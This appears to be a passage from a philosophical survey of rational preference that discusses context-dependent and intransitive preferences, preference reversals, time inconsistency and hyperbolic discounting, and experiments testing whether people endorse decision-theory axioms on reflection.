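The principle can also be hard to apply. In Filipović's example, Maurice will watch a documentary about mountains if he stays at home, and he would feel silly watching it after turning down real ones. For Broome, this feeling makes the outcome different if it changes how good the outcome is. But to judge whether feeling silly makes the evening worse in the relevant sense, we already need to know whether Maurice may rationally mind it. If we say he may, we need a reason why his feeling counts and Herb's hatred doesn't, but if we say he may not, he can fairly ask why he should ignore something that will spoil his evening.

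Herb's case may not require a theory of goodness, however. He says he wants only a good return, and the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on which other shares he could have bought, so the comparison with Volkswagen is irrelevant by his own standards. A theorist who thinks that preferences should track the agent's own desires and reasons can therefore ask whether the agent, thinking clearly, would regard the difference as a reason, as Maurice would and Herb would not.

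Filipović thinks that any test based on the agent's own interests will be too permissive. In a variation on the example, Herb expects Italian shares to do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War. If his other preferences also rest on expected returns, he believes that Fiat will beat Renault, Renault will beat Volkswagen, and Volkswagen will beat Fiat, which can't all be true. But an investor who wanted, for its own sake, never to own Fiat shares when Volkswagen shares were available would pass the test. That desire is very strange, but followers of Hume have never claimed that rationality rules out strange desires.

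James Dreier proposed another check in 1996. Maurice's new ranking implies that he would prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can't face this choice in practice, but he can imagine it. If he finds that he would still rather climb, his preferences are intransitive even under the finer description, so transitivity still rules out some preferences. Filipović objects that Herb could have whatever imaginary preferences he needs. This is true, though a person who redescribes the options only to win an argument may not really have those preferences.

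Mamou holds that decision theory applies only once a description includes everything that matters to the agent, so nobody can add details afterwards to escape a charge of inconsistency. A separate theory must then explain what makes a description acceptable. This helps against excuses made later, but Herb could insist from the start that the alternatives matter to him.

### Paying to avoid an offer

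One might hope that a money pump could show which description is right. Suppose that Maurice plans to stay at home, and someone uses Gustafsson's upfront pump on him. For £1, they will leave him alone. If he refuses to pay, they will offer him a trip to Rome, and if he refuses that, they will offer to take him mountaineering. Maurice knows that he would accept the last offer, because he doesn't want to be a coward. He would therefore accept the trip to Rome. But he would rather pay £1 and stay at home than go to Rome, so he pays.

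He could have stayed at home for free by refusing all three offers, but then he would have stayed out of cowardice. If that is a different outcome from the one he paid for, he bought something he could not have had for free. The polite guest might similarly pay a little to receive the bowl while it still had two apples in it.

Broome says something similar about the simple pump, in which Maurice pays for one exchange after another. He compares it to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, because offering Maurice the mountains takes away the guiltless evening at home he had before. Filipović replies that the exploiter knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and that money pumps have practical importance only if someone who satisfies the axioms is safe from such trades. The two sides disagree about what Maurice has lost because they describe his options differently. Anyone who uses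 a money pump to defend transitivity must therefore first settle how to describe the options.

### Whether people have such detailed preferences

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) raises a different problem with fine descriptions. Johanna drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next morning because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. If her options are just "coffee" and "tea", no consistent strict preference fits both choices. A theorist has to add the meeting and the caffeine to the descriptions of the options, and probably also how much milk is left, whether she is late, and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

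Johanna may never have thought about any option described in that much detail. She likes the taste of coffee and dislikes being nervous in meetings, and Thoma calls these coarse-grained attitudes. On an ordinary morning, half asleep, she makes coffee as soon as she thinks of it. Her choice can still be rational, because it serves her desires on balance whether or not she has compared the options as a whole. On the day of a meeting, if she is sensible, she will first consider whether coffee would make her nervous.

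Perhaps Johanna weighs the taste and the caffeine without noticing. Even so, Thoma sees no need to suppose that this weighing first produces a detailed preference, when it could produce the choice directly. Saying that Johanna wanted to stay calm also explains more than saying that she preferred one very long description to another. Thoma concludes that the preferences in decision theorists' models are best understood as summaries of what people choose or would choose.

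Hausman, who thinks that preferences are evaluations in people's minds, replies that context independence is an idealisation. To explain why Johanna drinks tea, he would add the meeting to the description and leave out the milk. Her ranking might still change if she had a sore throat, but this doesn't matter on a day when her throat is fine. He also argues that choices are no more detailed than attitudes. All Johanna does is drink coffee one day and tea the next, so anyone summarising her choices also has to decide which circumstances to mention. Saying what she would choose in other circumstances attributes to her a disposition that depends on her beliefs, and Hausman regards such a disposition as a mental preference.

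Hausman is right that defining preferences as choices doesn't remove the problem of how to describe them. But his reply that context independence is a harmless idealisation concerns explanation, and doesn't show that rationality requires it. If the requirement applies to coarse options such as coffee and tea, it is too strong, because there is nothing wrong with wanting coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday. It is empty if the descriptions of options include the whole context, because then no option can occur in two contexts. The requirement is useful only if the descriptions include whatever the agent has reason to care about and leave out the rest. Broome's principle is one way to decide what to include, and asking for the agent's own reasons is another.

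### Requirements within a domain

Filipović would rather give up fine descriptions of options. Filipović takes options to be things that people can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives, such as an evening at home or a trip to Rome. A description can include an option's history, so $100 that you stole is different from $100 that somebody gave you, but it can't include what you turned down. Maurice's preferences are then intransitive, but Filipović accepts that they are rational. Transitivity is therefore a requirement only in some domains.

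Maurice needs a way to choose without endlessly switching between options. Filipović suggests that he could take the first option he finds acceptable, much like what Herbert Simon called satisficing. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer similarly judges rules for choosing by how well they perform in a particular environment, and some rules that perform well allow intransitive preferences.

This lets people describe their options in an ordinary way, but Maurice avoids the cycle only by ignoring his preferences. If he considers mountaineering first and finds it acceptable, he will go mountaineering even when he could have gone to Rome, which he prefers.

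Anyone who accepts the proposal must also specify where transitivity applies. A natural answer is that it applies wherever the reasons for and against an option don't depend on the alternative. It would then apply to Herb's shares but not to Maurice's choice of how to spend his time. But we would again have to decide which of a person's reasons count. Saying that Maurice's preferences are transitive under the right description may differ less than it seems from saying that transitivity doesn't apply to them.

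### Two answers about the same jobs

Preferences can also vary when the options stay the same and only the question changes. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses an experiment from *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, published in 1999. College students considered job offers that were identical except for the salary and the number of days of holiday:

| | Annual salary | Days of holiday |
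|---|---|---|
| Job A | $31,500 | 15 |
| Job B | $36,500 | 5 |
| Job C | to be filled in | 5 |

In one task, the students chose between A and B or said they were indifferent. After some distractions, they did a matching task, in which they named the salary that would make C exactly as good as A.

Suppose a student answers $38,000, meaning that she is indifferent between A and C at that salary. C at $38,000 is better than B because it pays $1,500 more for the same holidays, so she ought to prefer A to B. Any answer above $36,500 implies that she prefers A, and any answer below it implies that she prefers B. Most students preferred B in the choice task but gave answers in the matching task that implied they preferred A.

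This inference assumes that nobody would turn down extra pay, all else being equal. Kim reports that Cubitt, Munro and Starmer tested this assumption in 2004 and found that exceptions to it could not explain such reversals.

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had begun to find reversals of this kind in the late 1960s, using gambles. People tended to choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a long shot with a big prize, but to put a higher price on the long shot. Other researchers have since found reversals with many kinds of options, and with real bets as well as hypothetical ones. Shafer thought the most fundamental result of three decades of experiments was that people's preferences depend on the question they are asked. This is one reason *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* calls context independence "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization".

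*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* suggests an explanation. People give more weight to the most prominent feature of the options when trying to tell the options apart than when trying to make them equal. If salary is the prominent feature of a job, it will count for more when the students choose than when they match.

The students can't defend themselves as the polite guest can, because neither job changes when the researcher asks a different question. Broome's principle would require a student to be indifferent between Job A when she is choosing and Job A when she is matching, and hardly anyone would object to this requirement.

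She might also have the defence that she has a preferential gap between A and B, like the woman who could not rank the army and the priesthood. She prefers C at $38,000 to B, but she might not prefer either to A. In that case she may choose B, and she may also name $38,000 when a researcher insists on a figure, because no figure is exactly right. Her answers don't contradict each other, since she was never indifferent between A and C. The gap doesn't explain why so many students leaned the same way, but the difference between choosing and matching might.

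### Coherence within a decision

Kim takes preference reversals as evidence that people often construct their preferences when they have to decide. What someone wants when choosing a holiday may therefore differ from what they want in general. Decision theorists usually assume that people bring the same standing beliefs and desires to every decision, so that coherence in each decision requires those beliefs and desires to be coherent. If people construct their preferences as they go, that requirement no longer follows. A theory of rationality should also cover how to construct preferences well.

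One could demand coherence across decisions directly, by requiring people to have a single set of preferences that serves for any decision they could face. Steve would violate this requirement if he preferred seafood to steak when planning a holiday, but not when deciding where to have lunch. Kim argues that people can't meet it. A decision could depend on any detail, so Steve would have to rank complete descriptions of the world, down to the position of every particle. Kim compares this to asking people to rank dog whistles by how much they would startle a dog. There is no point in demanding that the ranking be transitive if people can't hear the whistles.

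Steve can't avoid the problem by considering one feature at a time. If he ranks jobs separately by salary and by location, he still doesn't know how to rank them overall. Considering only what is relevant doesn't help much either, because how he spends a weekend could affect his work, his health and everybody he meets, and those effects could have further effects.

Kim therefore requires coherence only among the considerations that someone has set out to take into account by adopting a goal. For example, a runner who hasn't trained properly might decide to finish a marathon as long as it does her no lasting damage. This goal picks out two things she values, success and health, and determines how to trade them off. She should prefer finishing in some pain to stopping in good health, and stopping in good health to finishing with a permanent injury.

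By itself, this is very lenient. If Steve's only goal is to make money, he may be indifferent between two bets with the same expected winnings, even if one of them comes with a flogging. Kim says Steve is rational in a minimal sense but has chosen his goal badly. If he had thought about which goal to adopt, he would have preferred one that took pain into account.

People can also choose their goals inconsistently from one decision to the next. The student might have been thinking about saving money when she chose Job B, and about travelling when she named a salary for Job C. Each answer makes sense given its goal, but together they are not a coherent strategy for comparing jobs. Kim calls such people "flip-floppers" and considers them irrational in one sense, but leaves open how far we can reasonably expect them to change. On this view, rationality comes in degrees, as competence does.

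One could always go on to ask how to choose the goals by which one chooses goals. Kim doubts that rationality requires people to keep asking, and suggests that some goals can justify themselves. If Steve wants above all to be a good son, he can use that goal to decide which goals to adopt.

### The case for coherence across decisions

A defender of global coherence can answer that Kim's argument from human limits works only against a demand to rank everything. Avoiding conflicts among the preferences one already has is much easier. The student needn't think about donkeys or particles to notice that she has ranked the same two jobs in opposite ways.

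Kim doubts that there is any principled way to say which decisions should fit together, but it doesn't seem difficult in this case. Each job's salary and holidays are the same whichever question the researcher asks, and the student has learned nothing new about the jobs. If she cares about both saving and travelling, both matter to each of her answers.

Kim can accept most of this, since the student does lack a coherent strategy. They still disagree about whether the student has the same fault as a traveller who prefers London to Dubai, Dubai to Singapore and Singapore to London. Kim thinks not, because each of the student's answers is intelligible, while it is hard to see what the traveller values.

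But changing the goal for each pair of cities can make the traveller's three preferences intelligible, just as changing the descriptions can. The traveller might prefer London to Dubai for its theatres, Dubai to Singapore for its beaches, and Singapore to London for its food. Kim could reply that this is a single decision and should have a single goal, or that the traveller is choosing goals badly. Either reply needs a way to criticise goals. Kim already says that people have fairly stable values, such as health, wealth and leisure, from which goals select. If those values also determine which goals make sense, they will require some coherence across decisions.

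This doesn't mean the student should stick to whichever answer she gave first. Simon et al. (2008) question whether preferences constructed in one decision should carry over to others, because this would restrict people's freedom in many later choices. The little evidence they cite, from a 2003 study by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, suggests that constructed preferences usually don't spread far. If the student had started with the matching task and then made all her later choices agree with it, she might have given up thousands of dollars for extra holidays because a researcher once asked her for a number. Her preferences would be consistent but might be no closer to what she wants.

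### What would settle the question

Whether the preferences of the guest, Maurice and Herb may vary with context depends on which differences between outcomes can give someone a reason to prefer one of them. Broome believes a difference must actually make an outcome better or worse. If so, applying context independence requires a theory of what is good. If the difference only has to matter to the agent, context independence is weaker, but it still forbids the tenant's change of preference between flats A and B. He can't point to anything he cares about in either flat that changed when he saw flat D.

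Whether the student made a mistake depends on whether she would trade salary for holidays at the same rate however the question is put. Researchers could test this by asking her in several ways, pointing out where her answers conflict and giving her time to think. They could also ask how she feels about the job a year after taking it. If all the evidence supported the same rate, at least one of her original answers would have been a mistake.

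If her answers still conflicted after long reflection, that would be some evidence of a preferential gap. She could then give either answer without being irrational, but she would have to be careful about acting on both. Suppose she has an offer of $37,500 with five days of holiday. She might exchange it for Job A, because she named $38,000 in the matching task, and then exchange A for B, because she chose B over A. She would end up with the same five days of holiday and $1,000 a year less. Kim notes that when Chu and Chu put people through a money pump in a 1990 experiment, the participants' preference reversals disappeared.

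## Whether rational preferences must be stable over time

The student with the two job offers gave conflicting answers because the researcher asked her different questions. Preferences can also change when the question stays the same and only the date moves. Someone who hated olives at ten may order them at thirty, and nobody calls that irrational. Someone who resolves every night to get up at six, and every morning resets the alarm, seems to be making some kind of mistake. Whether either of them violates a requirement of stability depends on which of three claims the requirement makes:

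- Preferences do not change.
- The agent will later carry out the plan that now seems best, as long as nothing unexpected happens. Economists call this dynamic consistency.
- Preferences change only when the agent has a reason to change them.

A woman of 25 who loves nightclubs may foresee that she will prefer gardening at 50, and start saving for a garden. Her plan goes ahead even though her preferences change. By contrast, Rhoda, who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, plans to keep her £1m but wants to gamble it once she learns that the winning number is 11 or lower. Her utilities and her attitude to risk stay the same throughout. Shefrin (2025) counts both this kind of change of mind and ordinary procrastination as dynamic inconsistency. A man who wakes up preferring the sea to the mountains for no reason violates the third claim even if he had no holiday plans.

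Hausman's stability condition is weaker than the first claim because it covers only a limited period, which in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* is the period in which the agent is deliberating. If an economist uses a buyer's ranking on Monday to explain why the buyer chose the estate car on Friday, that ranking has to last until Friday. If the buyer comes to prefer the van on Wednesday, the explanation fails, but the buyer may have done nothing wrong. Turning the condition into a norm would require showing that the change was a mistake by the buyer's own standards, or that it wrecked plans the buyer needed.

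According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, together with changes in prices and incomes, could explain addiction, habits, fashions and the effects of advertising. If they were right, people's basic preferences would change less than they seem to, but it would not follow that people ought to keep the same ones.

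### Waiting a day for £10

Suppose a saver discounts the future hyperbolically, so that £x in t days is worth x/(1 + 0.2t) to her now. She can have £100 on one day or £110 the day after.

| When the £100 is due | Value of £100 | Value of £110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 |
| In 30 days | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 |

A person might prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. When the payments are a month away, she plans to wait for the £110. Five days before the £100 is due, she values the two payments equally, at 50 each. After that she prefers the £100, and she takes it when the day comes.

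This can't happen to someone who discounts at a constant rate, so that £x in t days is worth x·kᵗ for some fixed k between 0 and 1. One more day's wait always multiplies the value by k, so they prefer the £110 if k is above 100/110, or about 0.91, however far away the payments are. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered people who add up the utilities of different dates, weighting each by its distance from the present. Strotz showed that only discounting at a constant rate guarantees that they will confirm their plans whenever they reconsider them. This requires, for example, that they give 1957 and 1958 the same relative weight in 1957 as they did in 1956.

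A person who discounts at a constant rate can still be imprudent. With k = 0.5, they would always take £60 over £110 a day later, so they would hardly ever save, even though they would never break a plan.

Whether the saver's preferences change depends on how we identify the payments. Every morning she values money today, money tomorrow and money in 30 days just as she did the morning before, so her ranking changes only if we identify the payments by calendar date rather than by how far away they are. Using calendar dates seems better here, because her plan is about two particular payments, and what they will buy doesn't depend on when she thinks about them.

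Her two answers on the first day don't conflict either, since they concern four different payments. Someone could give the same answers for a good reason. Suppose a man thinks the person offering the money is equally likely to be honest or a crook who will vanish overnight. He takes £100 today over £110 tomorrow because he has only an even chance of getting the £110. He prefers £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days because the risk is the same for both. If the other person is still there on day 30, he knows that person is honest and waits for the £110 as planned. An experimenter who asked only on the first day couldn't tell him apart from the saver.

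### The change or the failure to foresee it

Economists widely treat discounting at a constant rate as the rational standard, and some see hyperbolic discounting as grounds for government intervention. Strotz was more lenient. He held that it isn't rational to follow an old plan just because it once looked best, and that there is "nothing patently irrational" about being in conflict with one's later self. But he thought rationality requires people to take that conflict into account, and he called those who don't spendthrifts.

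People who see the conflict coming have two strategies. They can bind themselves in advance, as Strotz did when he had his university pay his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although being paid in nine would have earned him interest he could have used. Or they can choose the best of the plans that they will actually carry out, which Strotz calls consistent planning.

The saver would pay up to 99p today to lock in the £110, because it is worth 15.28 to her and the £100 is worth 14.29. On day 30, she would pay up to £8.33 to undo this commitment. A bank could therefore charge her 90p today to make the commitment and £8 on day 30 to undo it. She would end up with £92 on day 30, when she could have had £100 without dealing with the bank. If she foresees that she will pay to undo the commitment, she won't make it, so she can avoid this loss without changing her preferences.

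It doesn't save her from every loss. Suppose she has a voucher for £110 on day 31, and the bank plans to offer her £100 for it on day 30. For 90p today, the bank will agree not to make the offer. She knows that she would accept the £100, so she pays, although she could have kept the voucher for free by refusing the offer.

This case has the same form as Gustafsson's upfront money pump, but it is weaker evidence of irrationality. The professor's preferences stayed the same throughout, while the saver's change between today and day 30, and her ranking is coherent on each day. She pays 90p to stop herself acting on her later preference, as someone might buy a lock for the biscuit tin. Anyone who still thinks she is irrational needs a requirement of rationality that applies to her preferences across both days.

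Rawls proposed one possible requirement, that rational people care equally about all parts of their lives, since a mere difference in time is no reason to care less about one of them. On this view, the saver should wait for the £110 in both cases. But so should someone who discounts at a steep constant rate and never breaks a plan. Rawls's principle is therefore a substantive requirement, not a structural one.

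### Rationality one moment at a time

In *Reasons without Persons*, Brian Hedden defends time-slice rationality, the view that no requirement of rationality covers more than one time. A time-slice is a person at a moment. Lenman's review, *Reasons without Humans*, quotes the view's two principles. Synchronicity is the claim that "all requirements of rationality are synchronic", meaning that they concern how a person is at one time. Impartiality is the claim that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should affect what you think now in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

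*Diachronic Norms of Rationality* makes clear that Hedden has to rule out irreducibly diachronic requirements, which someone can violate without violating any requirement on how they are at a particular time. Hedden can accept that people who keep changing their minds are often irrational, as long as we can trace the fault to how they were at a particular time.

One of Hedden's arguments comes from puzzles about personal identity. Imagine that a machine scans a woman, destroys her body and builds two exact copies. If her past preferences were binding on her later self, each copy would need to know whether she was the original woman to know what she ought to prefer. But the answer seems irrelevant to ordinary choices, such as what to have for lunch. Hedden also argues that rationality depends on what is in a person's mind now, so a preference someone has forgotten can't make their present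 one irrational.

On this view, the saver is rational on both day 1 and day 30, provided that on day 1 she foresees what she will do. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, concludes more generally that rationality does not require dynamic consistency. The paper argues against updateless decision theory, on which agents should follow the policy they would have chosen before they learned which situation they were in.

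Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons without Persons* explains why many people will resist the view that rational preferences need not be stable over time. To finish a degree, a student has to choose a subject, stay with it and take the right courses, so it seems that a rational student must have some lasting commitment.

Suppose the woman who can't rank the army and the priesthood reconsiders her choice every Monday. She joins the army one week and enters the seminary the next, and after five years she has finished training for neither. Yet every Monday her preferences were coherent, and she preferred no other option to the one she chose.

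Hedden can reply that after a few such Mondays she should expect to switch again, which gives her a reason, at that moment, to sign a binding contract. If she couldn't have predicted her own behaviour, she was unlucky rather than irrational. But suppose she predicts it correctly and has no contract to sign. A week in the seminary is then no worse than a week in the army, so she may keep switching, and Hedden has to say that nothing in the five years was irrational.

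### Reasons to keep to a plan

Michael Bratman would say that she went wrong by reopening a question she had settled. For Bratman, intending to do something is more than preferring to do it. An intention settles the matter, so the agent can stop deliberating and start making other plans around it.

*Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* lists the features of human life that make it useful to reconsider a decision only when something relevant has changed. People have limited opportunities and must take the steps of a long project in the right order. Thinking takes time, and people often have to do it in poor conditions or with partial information. Their wants and principles may also shift. If a woman choosing between two careers follows this policy, she will finish training for one of them.

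This shows that keeping to plans is a good policy, but it is harder to show that she is irrational whenever she departs from it. On a particular Monday she may have plenty of time to think and lose little by switching. In later work, Bratman adds that people govern their own lives only if their plans are coherent over time. This gives her a reason to persist on that Monday as well, but only if she cares about governing her life in this way.

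*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one norm over time, which is to fill in the details of partial plans. Suppose a man intends to visit Rome in the spring but never chooses a date. On any day in winter, he can reasonably put off the choice until the next day. Hedden could say that the man becomes irrational on the last day for booking, because he intends to go and knows that he must book that day, but doesn't intend to book. That is a fault at a single time, but this reply blames only his attitudes on the last day, when he had been putting off the choice since December.

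Bratman's view also applies to the saver. She has planned to wait for the £110, and on day 30 she can expect that by the following evening she will be glad she waited. Bratman thinks this expectation can be a reason to resist temptation. But his view faces the same difficulty as McClennen's resolute choice. On day 30 she prefers the £100, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any importance she attaches to her plan should already be part of her preferences. If she gives the plan enough weight, she still prefers the £110 on day 30 and doesn't have to act against her preferences.

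Bratman's reasons then support a certain stability of preference. They apply while a plan is in effect, and new information can override them. They don't apply to the man who suddenly prefers the sea, because he hasn't booked anything.

### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit describes a case in which the later preference, unlike those in the cases so far, doesn't look like a lapse. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as somebody else.

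The nobleman's plan resembles Odysseus's plan for passing the Sirens. But Odysseus stops wanting to go home only while he hears the song, whereas the nobleman may change his mind for good. By fifty he may have thought about the matter for years and regard the document as the mistake of a boy who had never run an estate.

The young man can't be accused of poor foresight, and with his wife's help he will carry out his plan. Whether his later change of mind is a fault depends on why it happens. If he learns that the estates are so deep in debt that the gift would ruin the peasants, the young man would want the document revoked. If he has just grown used to comfort, the young man will call the change corruption and the older man may call it maturity, and it is hard to find a standard that both would accept.

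Parfit thinks of a person's life as a series of overlapping selves, connected more or less strongly by memory and character. If the connections are weak enough, it may be as reasonable for a young man to discount his older self's wishes as to discount a stranger's. In 1955, Strotz similarly compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the oldest always controls the money, everyone knows that the oldest will be the next to die, and each has his own favourites. He concluded that the principle of letting consumers decide for themselves has no clear meaning here, because it doesn't specify which brother is the consumer.

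### Giving other selves a vote

In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew treats such a person as a group whose members must decide together. The person choosing should take the utilities of their past, present and future selves and maximise a weighted average of them. Suppose that the nobleman's two selves value the options like this:

| | Give the land away | Keep it |
|---|---|---|
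| Young man | 10 | 0 |
| Older man | 0 | 8 |

If the young man gives himself a weight of 0.6 and the older man 0.4, giving the land away scores 6 and keeping it scores 3.2, so he should sign the document.

Pettigrew allows people to give more weight to the selves with whom they share more memories, beliefs and values, so it would be natural for the older man also to give himself 0.6. Giving the land away then scores 4 and keeping it scores 4.8, so he should try to get the document revoked. The nobleman has considered both selves each time, but he is still dynamically inconsistent because the weights shift with the self who is choosing, as the saver's discounts do. With equal weights, giving the land away would win by 5 to 4 at both ages, but Pettigrew doesn't think that rationality requires equal weights.

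The scores also have to be comparable, but von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are not comparable between people. If we multiplied the older man's utilities by four, keeping the land would win even by the young man's calculation. Pettigrew therefore needs some other way to compare how much the two selves care.

L. A. Paul questions whether people can know enough to do these sums. A woman who has never had a child may be unable to imagine how she would value being a mother, and having a child may change what she wants. Pettigrew suggests that she rely on other parents' reports. If 40 per cent of parents like her value parenthood at 2 and 60 per cent at 4, she can use the average of 3.2. Paul replies that a choice based on such figures wouldn't be authentically hers.

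The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks none of this is necessary, because under decision theory people should maximise expected utility by their present beliefs and desires. On this view, the young man should tie the older man's hands, and the older man should escape if he can. Isaacs's rule is much simpler and needs no weights, but under it the older man's wishes affect what the young man should do only so far as the young man already cares about them.

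### When keeping a preference would be the mistake

Rationality requires many changes of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes it prevents cavities. Suppose healthy teeth are worth 10 to her, she dislikes the taste of fluoride by 1, and she thinks it raises her chance of healthy teeth from 50 to 80 per cent. Fluoride toothpaste is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to her, and the ordinary kind 5. If she stops believing that fluoride works, the value of fluoride toothpaste falls to 4. If she still preferred it, her preference would no longer fit what she wants and believes.

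Richard Jeffrey's model of preference change covers cases like this. She already has preferences conditional on fluoride being useless, and these become her actual preferences when she accepts that it is. Her ranking of completely described possibilities never changes.

A change in one preference can also require changes in others. Suppose someone ranks three mustards A, B, C, from best to worst, and then comes to prefer C to A. She can't still prefer both A to B and B to C, because her preferences would form a cycle. She could move C to the top or A to the bottom. Models of this kind usually require the smallest change, but these two are equally small, so either is acceptable.

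Dietrich and List describe someone who, after suffering from gallstones, chooses food for its effect on health and stops caring whether it tastes rich. In their model, different properties have become salient, but the weighing relation stays the same. People sometimes seem to change how they weigh properties too, as the nobleman does if he comes to rank comfort above equality. It is hard to see what principle of rationality would forbid such a change.

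If preferences should track desires and reasons, any norm of stability has to be conditional. A preference should stay the same if the agent's desires and information do, and should change if they come to support a different ranking. Even this norm may not be a separate requirement. If her desires and beliefs support only one ranking today and are the same tomorrow, then a requirement to track them on each day, which Hedden could accept, already requires the same ranking on both days.

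A requirement that preferences be stable over time would add something in two kinds of case. In the first, a person's desires leave the choice open, as with the woman with two careers. In the second, the desires themselves change, as with the nobleman.

### What would settle the dispute

We can't tell from the saver's answers on day 1 whether she thinks getting money a day sooner is worth £10 or is simply drawn to money she can have at once. To find out, a researcher could follow her past day 30 and offer her a free lock on each of several later payments. If she always accepted the lock a month ahead, and always regretted it afterwards when she hadn't had one, her preference for the £100 would look like the pull of the Sirens, and there would be good reason to think it didn't reflect what she wanted. If she was content every time, she would simply be someone who likes to have her money early,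 and her only mistake would be making plans she wasn't going to keep.

Such a test would not help with the nobleman, because each self can stand by his own view however long he is questioned. The dispute in his case is about whether a person's earlier convictions have any authority over the later self. Someone who thinks they do must explain why they have more authority than a friend's convictions would.

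To decide between Hedden and Bratman, we need a case in which someone is coherent at every moment, foresees everything correctly, and still seems irrational over time. The woman who switches every Monday comes closest. Anyone who thinks she has merely wasted five years can agree with Hedden, but anyone who thinks she has also been irrational needs a norm over time. That norm could be about abandoning plans rather than changing preferences, since it would be hard to criticise her if she had stayed at home and changed only her daydreams from week to week.

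## Whether people accept the axioms on reflection

Savage corrected his own violations of the axioms once he noticed them, and his case for the axioms depends on whether other people would do the same. We can't tell just by watching how people choose, because someone might violate an axiom on purpose or by accident. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to distinguish deliberate violations from mistakes by showing people their violations and letting them choose again.

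### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon tested business executives on five postulates of decision theory. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) describe the procedure in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. The executives made some choices, read arguments for and against the postulates, and discussed them with MacCrimmon for about half an hour. They could then change their answers. Most of their choices fitted the postulates either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have unintentionally steered the executives towards the postulates.

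Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) used written arguments instead. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices, with imaginary money. Those who violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, and the others read an argument for violating it. When everyone chose again, violating the principle was still the most common pattern. In another experiment, Slovic and Tversky showed people both arguments before they chose. The results were puzzling, as Benjamin and colleagues point out, because people found the argument against independence more convincing, but most of them chose as expected utility theory requires in the Allais problem.

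Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the experiment with one-sided arguments, using 147 students and real money. About 41 per cent of the students violated the sure-thing principle before reading an argument, and about as many did so afterwards. The arguments did change many students' choices, but in both directions. Of the 60 students who had violated the principle, 32 switched to obeying it after reading Savage's side. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading his. The violations also became less random. At first they ran about equally in both directions, but afterwards 50 of the 61 were of the kind Allais had defended, partly because nobody had argued for the other kind. Humphrey and Kruse (2025) also found that many people stood by their violations.

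Either argument can persuade people, so if they change their minds after hearing only one, that is weak evidence that their original choice was a mistake.

### Rules that choose for you

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people whether they accepted an axiom as a general rule before showing them that they had broken it. The 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, earned about $14 each. For each of six axioms, subjects could either have a choice made for them according to the rule or make it themselves, and this decision could affect their earnings. For example, if a subject who had accepted transitivity chose A over B and B over C, A would be chosen over C for them.

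The researchers mixed the axioms with "control axioms", which are their opposites. The control version of transitivity is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers C to A. If subjects accepted rules only to please the experimenter or to save effort, they should have accepted the control axioms too.

The subjects then made 33 choices among lotteries that had led people to violate the axioms in earlier studies. Suppose someone can choose a 20 per cent chance of $10, a 40 per cent chance of $6 or a 20 per cent chance of $7. They might choose the $10 lottery, but switch to the $6 lottery when the $7 lottery is removed. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the same condition as contraction consistency, which Sen's polite guest violated. Finally, the subjects saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop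 the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

They accepted the real axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the control axioms about 10 per cent of the time. But accepting an axiom did not help them to follow it. Subjects violated axioms they had accepted in 30 per cent of cases and axioms they had not accepted in 24 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 468 conflicts between choices and real axioms, subjects resolved 47 per cent by changing their choices to fit the axiom and 13 per cent by dropping the axiom, and left 37 per cent unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards.

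The results vary widely by axiom. The table shows the share of conflicts in which subjects changed their choices to fit the rule, with the number of conflicts in brackets.

| | Real axiom | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 79% (52) | 43% (7) |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 78% (63) | 14% (42) |
| Transitivity | 66% (41) | 0% (22) |
| Branch independence | 55% (22) | 25% (8) |
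| Independence | 34% (96) | 24% (29) |
| Stochastic dominance | 29% (194) | 44% (16) |

Consistency here means making the same choice when offered the same options again. Stochastic dominance requires people to choose one lottery over another if it gives them a better chance of winning at least any given sum. Branch independence, like the sure-thing principle, requires people to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common, and the choices in the Allais paradox violate it.

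### One axiom at a time

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, obtained the same overall figures from the original data but objected to the analysis. The original analysis gave extra weight to axioms with more questions and to people with more violations, and it treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people. After correcting for these problems as far as they could, they compared each axiom with its opposite. Subjects were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

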